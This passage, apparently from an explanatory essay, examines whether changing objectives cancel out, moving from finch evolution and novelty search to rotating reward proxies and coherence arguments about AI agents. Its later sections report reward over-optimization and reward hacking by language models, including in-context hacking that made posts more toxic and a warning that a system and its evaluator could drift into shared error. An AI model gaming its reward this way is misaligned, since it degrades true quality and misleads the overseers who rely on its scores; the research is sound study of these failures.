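| Body size | 8 of 25 | Smaller |
| Beak size | 5 of 26 | None |
| Beak shape | 2 of 26 | More pointed |

Beak size is a good example of cancellation. It fell, rose sharply, then fell again, and the birds of 2001 had beaks almost exactly as large as those of 1973. After ten years it was the only one of the three traits that had changed, but after thirty years the other two differed from their starting values, so reversals don't always bring a population back to where it started. Grant and Grant conclude that nobody could have predicted the end state from the beginning. But thirty years is only about seven generations of these finches, and with so few episodes of selection, an unbiased random walk would often finish near its start as well.

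In the other species, the cactus finch, selection repeatedly favoured large bodies and never favoured small beaks, yet the birds became smaller. They had begun to interbreed with the medium ground finch, a smaller species, after heavy mortality among female cactus finches left many males without mates of their own kind. Only a few pairs interbred, but the cactus finch population was small, and their descendants made up a sizeable part of it. When Grant and Grant removed the known hybrids from the data, most of the odd features of the change in beak shape disappeared. So a consistent objective can fail to produce progress if another process has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

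Clark-Wolf, Boersma and colleagues, in *Increasing environmental variability inhibits evolutionary rescue in a long-lived vertebrate*, report a similar conflict in Magellanic penguins. Selection on body size was strong, but some conditions favoured larger penguins and others smaller ones, so body size did not evolve consistently in either direction. They warn that this could stop many long-lived species from adapting fast enough to avoid extinction.

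Biologists disagree about how common such reversals are. In 2009, Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson reviewed 89 field studies with more than 5,000 estimates of selection, and concluded that its strength and direction vary considerably over time. Morrissey and Hadfield reanalysed the same data in 2012 and found that directional selection looked very steady once they allowed for sampling error. They thought real reversals might still matter, but that the available data didn't demonstrate them.

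Sampling error alone could make selection seem to change direction. Suppose that half of a group of 100 birds survive each year, and that larger beaks give a small advantage, enough to raise the survivors' average by 0.05 standard deviations, which is about the median strength in the finch study. Chance differences in which birds die add an error of about 0.1 standard deviations, so the measured effect will have the wrong sign in about 31% of years. The measured direction will differ between any two years about 43% of the time, even though the true direction never changes.

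The finch reversals are better supported than most, because Grant and Grant counted only the statistically significant episodes when they compared directions. But if Morrissey and Hadfield are right about the rest, selection in many wild populations has had a fairly consistent objective, and biologists can't cite those populations as evidence that shifting objectives cancel out.

### Getting to a hard goal faster by changing it

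Switching targets can also help. In 2007 Nadav Kashtan, Elad Noor and Uri Alon simulated digital genomes evolving toward a set goal. Evolution could speed up if the goal kept changing, according to *Switching Goals*, the Weizmann Institute of Science's account for general readers.

In some of the simulations, the genomes described electronic circuits made of simple gates. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with four inputs, x, y, w and z, each on or off. Under the first goal, the circuit should switch on if exactly one of x and y is on and exactly one of w and z is on. Under the second goal, either condition is enough. The goal switched every 20 generations.

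These goals require the same output for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, which is the average for two goals chosen at random. But most of the computation is the same for both, because a circuit for either goal can use one part to compare x with y and another to compare w with z. Circuits that evolved under switching goals had these two parts, plus a third that combined the results. Changing a few connections was enough to convert a circuit from one goal to the other. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were more compact, with 10 gates instead of 11 in the example, but typically had no separable parts.

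The researchers measured how many generations a population needed to produce a perfect circuit from a random start. Populations with switching goals got there much sooner, and the advantage was bigger for harder goals. For the circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution took with a fixed goal. So if one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up is about five times as large, and it takes only about twice as long with switching. When the goals were random and shared no parts, switching rarely helped, and populations usually made little progress on any of them.

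Kashtan and colleagues explain the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. A reduced version has two settings, a and b. The first goal requires a + b = 1 and the second requires a − b = 1. The solutions to each goal form a line on a graph, and the two lines cross at a = 1, b = 0. Suppose the system starts at (0, 3) and always moves straight to the nearest solution of the current goal. Under the first goal, it moves to (−1, 2). When the goal switches to the second, it moves to (1, 0) and stays there, because that point satisfies both goals.

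These two moves are at right angles, so their correlation is zero. The distance formula for random walks, which would predict slow progress from such steps, doesn't apply here because it assumes pushes that don't depend on the system's position. Pursuing each goal removes a different part of the error without restoring what the other removed.

With only the first goal, the system would reach the line just as quickly and then move slowly along it. The model applies a small penalty to large settings, which gradually pulls the system toward the solution with the smallest penalty, (0.5, 0.5). The weaker the penalty, the longer this takes. But the system already meets its goal as it moves along the line, and the penalty at (0.5, 0.5) is half that at (1, 0). The model's speed-up therefore compares the time to reach two different end points, and the fixed goal leads to the better one for that goal.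 The circuit results are stronger evidence because the researchers measured the time to get a working circuit. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out the plateaus and dead ends that make real searches hard.

The model also explains the confusion with random goals. In a space with many settings, the sets of solutions to two random goals almost never overlap. The system ends up moving around the place where they come closest, which is usually a poor solution to both. A system that alternates between two fixed targets reaches the same kind of compromise, but here the compromise is of no use for either goal.

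### A search with no goal at all

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the goal. In novelty search, their algorithm, selection favours whatever differs most from what has come before. They tried it on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had a small neural network for a brain, sensors for nearby walls and a rough compass that pointed to the exit. The score for a robot that finished at point x was

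novelty(x) = average distance from x to the k nearest finishing points of other robots,

where the other robots came from the current population and an archive of earlier, unusual ones. A corner that earned a high score for the first robot to reach it was worth little once several others had finished there.

For comparison, the same evolutionary program ran with a score for finishing close to the exit, and again with random scores. The mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot could get a good closeness score by getting stuck in one. In the hard maze, the path to the exit passed through places where the closeness score was much lower. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

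| What selection favoured | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average, while the goal-directed search, which aimed for the exit, needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, the goal-directed search did no better than random selection.

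The last column shows where the method fails. With two outer walls gone, a robot could wander into unlimited empty space, where every new spot counted as novel, so it could score well without learning to get round walls. The outer walls had partly directed the search, as a goal normally does. Cuccu and Gomez came to a similar conclusion in *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), where they tried a task with far more possible solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for the goal.

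Other things matter besides the number of possible behaviours. Novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze when it compared robots by 200 points along their routes instead of by where they finished, even though this makes vastly more behaviours count as different. One explanation is that the search starts with very simple neural networks and adds to them gradually. Erratic routes usually need a complicated network, so the search tries simple, orderly routes first.

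Novelty search can support either answer to the main question. The behaviour it favours keeps changing, and the exit is never part of the score, so the step objectives don't share the target that the run eventually reaches. But "be different" is a fixed rule, and in an enclosed maze it predictably spreads robots into every corner they can reach. Someone who thinks strong optimization needs a shared objective could reasonably count this rule as one.

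They could also point out that the experimenters never gave up the goal completely, because the program had to check each robot for success in order to stop at the right time. Novelty search in the hard maze went through an average of 35,000 robots to find one success, and picking out that one takes about 15 bits of selection for reaching the exit. But the runs with random scores had the same check and as many as 250,000 robots to choose from, and they still failed nine times out of ten, so most of novelty search's success comes from selecting for novelty.

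### Why switching helps some searches and not others

After a switch, it matters more whether the two targets share parts than whether they look alike. High oil and low oil are targets for the same trait, but any gene that helps with one hinders the other. The two circuit goals require different outputs for half of all inputs, yet a part that helps with one also helps with the other. A population can also become better prepared for familiar kinds of change. *The variability of evolvability* explains that the way genes produce traits can itself evolve, so that new variation tends to fall in the directions that past selection favoured. *Facilitated Variation* finds that simulated genomes carry information about their past goals, which helps them with new goals related to the old ones.

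Most pairs of environments are less neatly related than the two circuit goals. The University of Vermont's *One and done not enough* describes a study in which Csenge Petak, Lapo Frati and colleagues put digital organisms through 105 different changing environments. Change helped some populations reach higher fitness than they would have otherwise, and hindered others. A population's starting point also made a large difference. Petak gives the example of fruit flies, which might become well adapted to both warm and cold if the two alternate. If drought and rain alternate, the flies might have to start adapting again after every wet season.

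The effect of switching also depends on timing. In the circuit model, switching makes a difference only if the goals change before the population would have solved a fixed one. If the goals' best solutions differ slightly, each goal also has to last long enough for the population to adjust. In laboratory evolution experiments that alternated between two growth conditions, switching sometimes sped up adaptation and sometimes slowed it down, depending on how often the conditions changed and which condition came first.

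Progress also has to survive the next switch. The circuits kept their two comparing parts because those parts helped meet both goals. When the goals in Kashtan and colleagues' model stopped changing, the separate parts slowly disappeared, because a solution without them met the single goal more efficiently. By design, novelty search keeps its gains in the archive, which discourages robots from returning to places the search has already covered. Even a short archive can be enough, since novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs when the archive held only the latest 250 entries.

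Evolving two populations against each other shows what can happen without such protection. Each population is a moving target for the other, and programmers hoped this would lead to an endless arms race. There have been some impressive successes, but the populations often cycle through the same strategies. One population evolves a strategy that beats its current opponents, the opponents change to counter it, and the population loses the strategy because it no longer helps. When the old opponents later return, the population has to evolve it again.

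The last difference is whether anyone needs one particular result. The maize breeders wanted more oil, so every generation of selection for less oil took them further from that goal. Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by picking the ones they like, has no such target, and its users have produced striking images that nobody planned. When researchers made some of those images the explicit target of the same algorithm that had first evolved them, it couldn't find them again. The users had reached them through pictures that looked nothing like the final images, and a search that rewards resemblance discards such pictures.

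So a search whose target keeps changing can go far and find remarkable things, but it can't be relied on to find one specific thing. That unreliability is much less reassuring when the concern is harm, because a search can reach a harmful result that nobody was aiming for. For example, novelty search would probably have found a trapdoor in the enclosed maze if there had been one.

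## Does changing the proxy between rounds limit Goodhart's law?

If selection has a large effect only when it keeps pushing in the same direction, developers could limit Goodhart's law by changing the proxy every round. Every proxy partly measures real quality, so gains in quality would add up while the proxies' errors cancel. This works only to the extent that the errors differ, because an error that all the proxies share adds up as steadily as quality does.

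### The shared-error formula

Suppose each proxy's score is the true value plus an error. The errors have variance s², and any two proxies' errors have correlation c. If a developer averages k proxies, the error variance of the average is

s²(c + (1 − c)/k).

As with the random walk, the k errors contribute s² each, the k(k − 1) pairs contribute cs² each, and averaging divides the total by k². With c = 0.3 and k = 10, the variance of the average error is 0.37s², and adding more such proxies cannot bring it below 0.3s². Three proxies with unrelated errors give 0.33s², which is lower than these ten give, and four give 0.25s², which is lower than any number of proxies with c = 0.3 can give.

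Now suppose the developer uses the proxies one at a time, in successive rounds of mild selection. Each score has three independent ingredients: true quality, an error common to all the proxies, and an error peculiar to that proxy. Mild selection on a score raises each ingredient in proportion to its variance. If quality has variance 1, s² = 1 and c = 0.3, then a round that raises quality by 1 unit also raises the shared error by 0.3 and the proxy's own error by 0.7. After ten rounds:

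| | True quality | Shared error | Proxies' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proxy every round | 10 | 3 | 7, all of one kind |
| Ten different proxies | 10 | 3 | 0.7 of each of ten kinds |

Changing the proxy spreads the private errors thinly but does nothing about the shared one, which acts as a consistent objective that nobody chose.

Whether this delays Goodhart's law or prevents it depends on the harm the errors do. Suppose small errors are nearly harmless but the harm grows quickly, so that each kind of error costs 0.05 times its square. The net benefit is then quality minus those costs:

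| Proxies | Round when net benefit peaks | Net benefit at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One throughout | 17 | 8.6 |
| Ten in rotation | 72 | 36 |
| A new one every round | 108 | 53 |
| A new one every round, with no shared error | Never | Keeps growing |

In this model, changing proxies makes the peak later and higher, but removes it only if the proxies have no error in common. If every round is equally strict, all four rows have the same number of bits of selection, so changing proxies affects only net progress.

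Averaging the ten proxies in every round produces the same mixture of quality and error as rotating through them. With equally strict selection, averaging reaches that mixture about 20% faster, but it requires ten scores per option instead of one.

A developer can't find c from how well the proxies agree. With the numbers above, any two proxies' scores have a correlation of 0.65. Two proxies with smaller errors (s² = 0.54) and no shared error would have the same correlation. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs some measure of the true value.

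### Small errors that line up

Shared error also matters when the system makes many small decisions toward one large task. Suppose a project involves 1,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and fails if at least 50 are wrong. The chance of failure is less than one in a billion billion if the errors are independent, but 1% if one hidden flaw makes all the decisions wrong together. The average error rate is the same in both cases. Similarly, a majority vote of three checkers who are each wrong 1% of the time is wrong about 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent, but 1% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

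This problem came up in a 2018 online discussion of AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's research agenda. Christiano hoped to train systems to keep a wide margin around irreversible harm. A critic replied that avoiding catastrophe isn't a separate part of a big task. Splitting the task into small decisions protects against a few random bad ones, but a system with a flawed picture of the world is more likely to make many correlated mistakes. Christiano agreed that the risk of catastrophe can't be separated from the rest of the work.

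Christiano's main answer to unfamiliar inputs was to keep training on whatever the system encounters. Under certain assumptions, a learner that keeps receiving corrections can underperform only by a limited total amount, even if the inputs keep changing. Another participant objected that this limit could still allow 1,000 wrong answers in a row. Christiano agreed, and said that one could then run the test 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of the training. The limit therefore holds even if errors aren't independent, as long as someone notices and corrects them. Christiano also acknowledged that a system could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until corrective data arrived, which would generally be too late to prevent a catastrophic failure.

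Repeated correction is thus a reasonable plan for errors that people can see and recover from. Researchers have tested whether it works for reward models.

### One fixed proxy, then several at once

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a way to measure what happens when a language model trains against a fixed reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes their set-up, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and provides the preferences used to train a smaller proxy. This lets researchers track both scores during training. The proxy score almost always keeps rising, while the gold score rises for a time and then often falls, a pattern known as over-optimization. Larger proxies and more data reduce it.

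The first response was to use several reward models at once. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that such ensembles reduce over-optimization but don't eliminate it, because the reward models share some mistakes and the language model exploits them. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the random seed for the final stage of training. In the formula, separate pretraining probably lowers c.

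Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of the floor. They consider reward models drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs, and a language model trained as well as possible on the average of n of them. As n grows, the language model's true performance approaches that of a model trained on the source's expected score, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. That is the best possible outcome if the expected score is right, but otherwise the average converges on a score that includes the reward models' shared bias.

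Even if that shared bias hardly matters under mild optimization, it can become important under stronger optimization. Let λ be the weight of the usual penalty for departing from the original model, so that a smaller λ allows stronger optimization. If training reaches its optimum, an answer that the reward model overrates by one unit becomes e^(1/λ) times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly rated answer. That factor is 2.7 for λ = 1 and 55 for λ = 0.25.

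A system can over-optimize without any training if it can see the results of its own actions. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking. In one experiment, a language model wrote social media posts, saw which ones got more engagement, and used those posts to write the next. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Each revision was small, but the feedback pushed them all in the same direction. Varying the topics wouldn't have prevented this if hostile posts attracted more attention on every topic.

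### A different checklist every time

For questions with no single right answer, developers often write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each question. A language model judge checks each answer against every criterion. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a model that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary may earn credit on all those questions.

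In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded all answers to a given question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were comparable. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. It cost 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for checking.

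With a fixed medical rubric, a model with eight billion parameters reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. By step 600 the training judge's score had risen to 72%, while the gold score had fallen below its peak. In science the fall was much larger. These are the gold scores for the same size of model:

| | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
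|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the fixed rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peak scores were close, so a developer who stopped the fixed-rubric run at the right moment would have got a better model than either dropout run produced by the end. But finding that moment requires a gold judge, so a slower decline is valuable to a developer who doesn't have one. When Yang and colleagues ran the fixed rubric and the 50% version for two full passes through the data, the advantage lasted, which suggests that dropout did more than delay the same collapse by a few hundred steps.

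It's a little surprising that dropout helps, because averaged over the random draws, training still pushes toward the full rubric, much as the changing objectives in stochastic gradient descent add up to optimization of their average. But dropout also adds noise, which is greatest for an answer whose advantage depends on a single criterion and small for an answer that is better in many ways, so it may slow the learning of narrow tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation. It would also explain why the decline continued, because noise doesn't remove an error present throughout the rubric.

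Near-duplicate criteria are a small-scale test of the shared-error idea. Suppose three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped. All three are removed 12.5% of the time if they are dropped independently, and 50% of the time if they are dropped as a block. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together gave higher gold scores than dropping the same share independently, in both subjects and at all three model sizes. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers, did worse than a fixed rubric, possibly because the model was learning to exploit those criteria. Its gold score on the medical questions averaged 27.0%.

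### Going back to the judges

Dropout reuses the same criteria, but a developer can also collect new judgements. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer repeats the process several times, training a new reward model each time on comparisons of the latest answers.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of RLHF in which the proxy reward model changed between rounds. Their language model had 410 million parameters and their main reward models had 70 million. A reward model with seven billion parameters replaced the human judges, comparing answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The proxy came closer to this larger model with every round, though the gains mostly levelled off after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

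The improvement was clearest far from the starting model. In the first round, the gold score fell steeply to below zero once the language model had departed from the starting model by more than about 200 nats (289 bits), but in the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. A large departure therefore did less damage when the reward model had learned from the kind of answers the optimization produced. Unlike most of the evidence about changing proxies, this evidence covers both departure and net progress.

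The best method added the new comparisons to all the old ones. Training only on the latest comparisons was less effective, and so was averaging the old and new reward models, at least when the models were small. Simply changing the proxy thus helped less than also keeping the information from earlier rounds. Progress in the circuits that evolved under switching goals also depended on keeping what earlier rounds had achieved.

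The language model itself, however, did best when each round started again from the original model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, it didn't recover after over-optimizing twice, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, which made it hard for a better reward model to correct it. Resetting avoided this, but it also kept the small changes to the language model from accumulating across rounds, and Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how far the model can improve.

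The same problem occurs with repaired proxies in newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients as a counsellor. They listed the bad habits the reward model had encouraged, such as stacking several questions together, and built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the better answer had none of them. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. When they trained the language model against it, quality again rose and then fell, but this time different bad habits caused most of the fall.

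That result is evidence that one thorough repair will not be enough. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's proposal to keep correcting the system as it changes. Baldo and colleagues tried something much closer to his proposal.

### Correcting the proxy as it fails

The Dynalize method keeps the same reward model but pairs its score with a changing list of penalties. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for dubious habits in the ones that scored well, and can add one new penalty to the list. A judge then deducts half a point from an answer for each listed habit it shows. Penalties that no longer apply to any sampled answer are removed from the list.

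Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a separate run on creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Baldo and colleagues measured quality with outside benchmarks over 200 training steps:

| | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Creative writing, peak | Creative writing, final |
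|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Unlike random dropout, the penalties clearly raised the peak as well as slowing the fall. This makes sense because each new penalty opposes an error that has already begun to accumulate, rather than relying on errors to cancel by chance. The errors that keep growing are therefore mainly those that the second model doesn't detect.

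A shared blind spot could also have made the results look better than they were, because the main judge on the counselling benchmark was GLM 5.2, which also wrote the penalties. But when Kimi K3 judged the replies, the final advantage was slightly larger, at 0.52 points compared with 0.43. A more basic limit is that the method reacts only after a habit has appeared in several answers. The "Okay" habit spread as fast as before until a penalty mentioned it, a delay that is acceptable for a verbal tic but not for an action that can't be undone.

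Some researchers go further and train the proxy and the system together. *CoRe* (2026) does this for a video generator, updating the reward model five to ten times for each update of the generator. The gap between the reward model's scores for generated and real videos grew during training when the reward model was fixed, but stayed near zero with joint training. A small gap is weak evidence of quality because, as *CoRe* acknowledges, a generated video may match a real one's score without being as good. *CoRe* therefore adds a second term that pulls the generator directly toward the features of good real videos.

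Real videos provide information from outside the loop. Methods that rely more on a model's own judgements have less protection. *The Flip Side of RLHF* describes self-rewarding language models, which improve their answers and their reward modelling together. It also proposes a reward model that improves through self-supervision on the language model's latest answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a system and its evaluator can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. The two might keep changing and agree more and more closely while their shared error grows.

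### The price in useful progress

Changing proxies has almost no downside if the new ones are as good as the old. When Yang and colleagues dropped 30% to 50% of the criteria, the models still scored about as well on the full rubric for the training questions, and the method needed no extra calls to the judge. When they dropped 60%, the average late gold score on the medical questions fell half a point below the fixed rubric's. The researchers had expected this once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

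The alternative proxies are often worse than the original, because a developer starts with the best one available. In the three-ingredient model, raising a proxy's error variance from 1 to 4 cuts the true progress from an equally strict round of selection by 37%. Rotating in several such proxies would lose much of the benefit of selection. Iterated feedback takes more work, because each round needs fresh judgements and training each new reward model on all the old comparisons takes longer every time. Dynalize needs a judge to read every training answer.

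Rotating proxies can also weaken selection for something people want. If only one proxy in ten measures whether an answer is safe, safety gets a tenth of the selection it would get if every round used that proxy, the same reduction that applies to a private error. The formula counts only what the proxies share as signal or shared error, so it doesn't distinguish a value that one proxy alone captures from that proxy's private error. A developer who knows of such a value would do better to make it a fixed requirement in every round and vary only the proxies for everything else.

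## Does acting over long horizons make an agent's choices consistent?

Developers can deliberately vary an agent's objectives, but its choices may still become more consistent over time. Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to act more and more as if they had a single objective, even if nobody gave them one, because inconsistent choices waste resources and the waste adds up over a long run.

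### Paying to go in circles

The best-known argument for this is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the academic pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The academic is now back with the original contract, $60 poorer, and just as willing to make the same swaps again. Each swap is an improvement by the academic's own preferences, much as each vote that ruined Ann, Ben and Cath was an improvement for a majority.

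An agent that ranks the contracts in a fixed order can't lose money this way, because it stops trading once it has its favourite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, extends the argument to quantities in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down dialysis machines that cost $100,000 and save three people each. The price of the transplant would have bought ten machines and saved 30 people. An administrator who never misses a chance like this must act as if every life had the same price, say $500,000, paying for anything cheaper and refusing anything dearer. The administrator needn't have a price in mind, or care about money at all. (The rule is only exact if each option is small compared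 with the budget.)

When outcomes are uncertain, similar reasoning implies that the agent maximizes expected utility. It acts as if it scored every outcome, weighted each score by the outcome's probability and chose the action with the highest average. These scores are its utility function. Yudkowsky infers that a very capable agent will appear to people to have one. Perfect consistency takes too much computation, so the agent's choices may still go in circles somewhere, but people are unlikely to notice a circle that a much smarter agent missed.

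The argument is about net progress. An agent with circular preferences can make any number of trades and end up with the contract it started with, whereas an agent with a fixed ranking keeps its gains. The argument has little to do with departure from usual behavior, since an agent that pays to repeat the same cycle of trades a hundred times is also behaving very unusually.

### Does every agent already have a utility function?

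The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that having a utility function implies almost nothing about what an agent will do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour could come from a coherent agent, because the agent's utility function could rank that history above all others. The academic, for example, may enjoy swapping contracts. A robot that twitches for ever perfectly maximizes a function that scores 1 for each twitch it makes and 0 for anything else. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it wants nothing that anyone could offer, and it makes no progress toward anything.

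Shah's trick works only if the utility function can depend on the whole history. If it depends only on what the agent ends up with, no sensible plan would include the academic's three swaps, because they lead to the same contract and less money. The dispute is therefore largely about whether capable agents will care mainly about results, and the mathematics of utility can't settle that.

Yudkowsky has answered that training will make an agent's choices consistent. When developers grade a system on outcomes, attempts that go in circles get low grades, so training makes them rarer, much as evolution did with animals that wasted energy. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where goal-directed behaviour means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A force toward such behaviour can be weak, though,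 and may compete with others. Shah agrees that people will probably build goal-directed agents, but attributes this to what people want from AI and how they train it, not to a theorem.

One critic illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers who run a pretend stock market. They don't care about finishing with the most fake money and would rather make the prices display silly numbers, so easy profits go unclaimed. A defender replied that these students would soon run out of money, and then the consistent traders would set the prices. The reply is right about markets, where people who lose money also lose influence. Competition favours fast-growing firms in a similar way. But the reply depends on something that removes inconsistent behaviour, such as rivals or training that rewards results. Without that, an agent can go on changing its mind indefinitely. The house buyer who alternates between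 red and blue wastes no money unless they start replacing things they have already bought, such as the same lamp.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further than Shah in *There are no coherence theorems*. Yudkowsky and others often cite theorems as proof that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards. Thornley examined those theorems and found that none of them proves this. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't cover the risk of choosing such strategies. The complete class theorem does concern them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between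 them.

People's preferences often aren't complete. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, even if a dollar is added to the egg. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, so they must have a gap in their preferences.

Gaps seem to allow a new kind of money pump. Someone with the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap went against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley replies that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they would keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule defeats every money pump that relies on gaps. An agent can follow it without ever acting against its preferences,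 provided that its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z) and it can see which trades are coming. So an agent can be safe from these pumps without a utility function.

Critics ask how this differs from acquiring a preference. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent will always choose the album over the egg alone, just as if it now preferred the album. They have a point, because the rule makes the agent's choices consistent with its past ones and keeps it from ending up with something worse than an option it gave up. But the offers the agent happens to get determine which gaps in its preferences the rule fills. Two copies of the same agent could therefore end up with different apparent preferences, and the rule doesn't steer either of them toward a particular outcome.

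John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, came to a similar conclusion from financial markets. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth recalls an earlier argument that a market can fail to maximize any utility function, even if every trader in it maximizes one, and still be impossible to exploit. The market's preferences are incomplete, and its behavior depends on how it reached its present state. Wentworth also argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a committee of agents, each with a utility function.

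If every member of such a committee can veto any change that makes them worse off, the committee makes only changes that no member dislikes. Over a long run it can make a lot of progress on what its members all want, while everything else stays as it is. Unlike a majority vote, it can't cycle through the same options or leave everyone worse off. The overlap between the members' objectives determines how far the committee can get.

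In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by MIRI's Nate Soares, the character representing Wentworth argues that competition weeds out systems that lose resources to money pumps, but that there is no equally strong reason for systems to stop depending on their history. Soares's side answers that there is, because a history-dependent system passes up free gains, and a very capable system wouldn't.

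Suppose one trade would give the first member of a two-person committee 3 units of what they want and take 1 from the second, and a later trade would do the reverse. If each member vetoes the trade that hurts them, neither gains anything, but if they agree beforehand to accept both, each gains 2. A committee that made every deal of this kind would be trading off its members' interests at a fixed rate, in effect maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. Over a longer horizon, more trades can offset each other, so a committee has more reason to act as a single agent. But the members have to foresee the trades, and they have to trust each other, because once the first trade is done, the first member would do better to veto the second.

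### What a long task requires

Soares gave a separate argument in 2023, based on what long projects require rather than on trades or theorems. Long real-world projects run into obstacles nobody planned for. To succeed, an agent has to keep finding ways around them to reach the same result, and an agent that does this behaves as if it wants the result, whatever is going on inside it. Soares therefore expects the ability to do long tasks and this kind of wanting to develop together.

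Suppose a task has 100 stages, each with a 5% chance that something disrupts the agent's plan. An agent that follows a fixed script and can't recover succeeds about 0.6% of the time. An agent that recovers from 99% of disruptions succeeds 95% of the time. Its steps vary from run to run, but its goal stays the same. Now suppose this second agent also has a 1% chance at each stage of switching to an unrelated goal. It then succeeds only 35% of the time, and on a task with 1,000 stages it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Developers who select agents for success on long tasks will therefore tend to get agents that keep their goal until the task is finished.

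Yudkowsky has used a laser as an analogy for a plan whose parts all point the same way. The analogy fits well because the combined brightness of light waves follows the same formula as the squared distance between a walk's start and end.

The main reply to Soares is that all this may hold only within a task. Soares's argument gives no reason why an agent's goal must outlast the task. A builder can be stubborn about putting up a fence for one client and equally stubborn about taking one down for the next. One participant in the online debate likewise said that they could take an interest in an entirely new project without needing it to fit their old ones.

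The distance formula shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps of one unit each, walking straight within each task but in an unrelated direction for every new one. With tasks of length L, its typical distance from the start is √(10,000 × L):

| Steps per task | Number of tasks | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 5,000 |
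| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

An agent that is consistent only within hundred-step tasks gets ten times as far as one that changes direction at every step, and a tenth as far as one that never changes direction. As tasks get longer, it matters less whether an agent is consistent only within each task or across all of them. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about how agents behave, and developers who assign longer tasks will still get runs that go further in one direction.

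### A fixed goal and inconsistent choices

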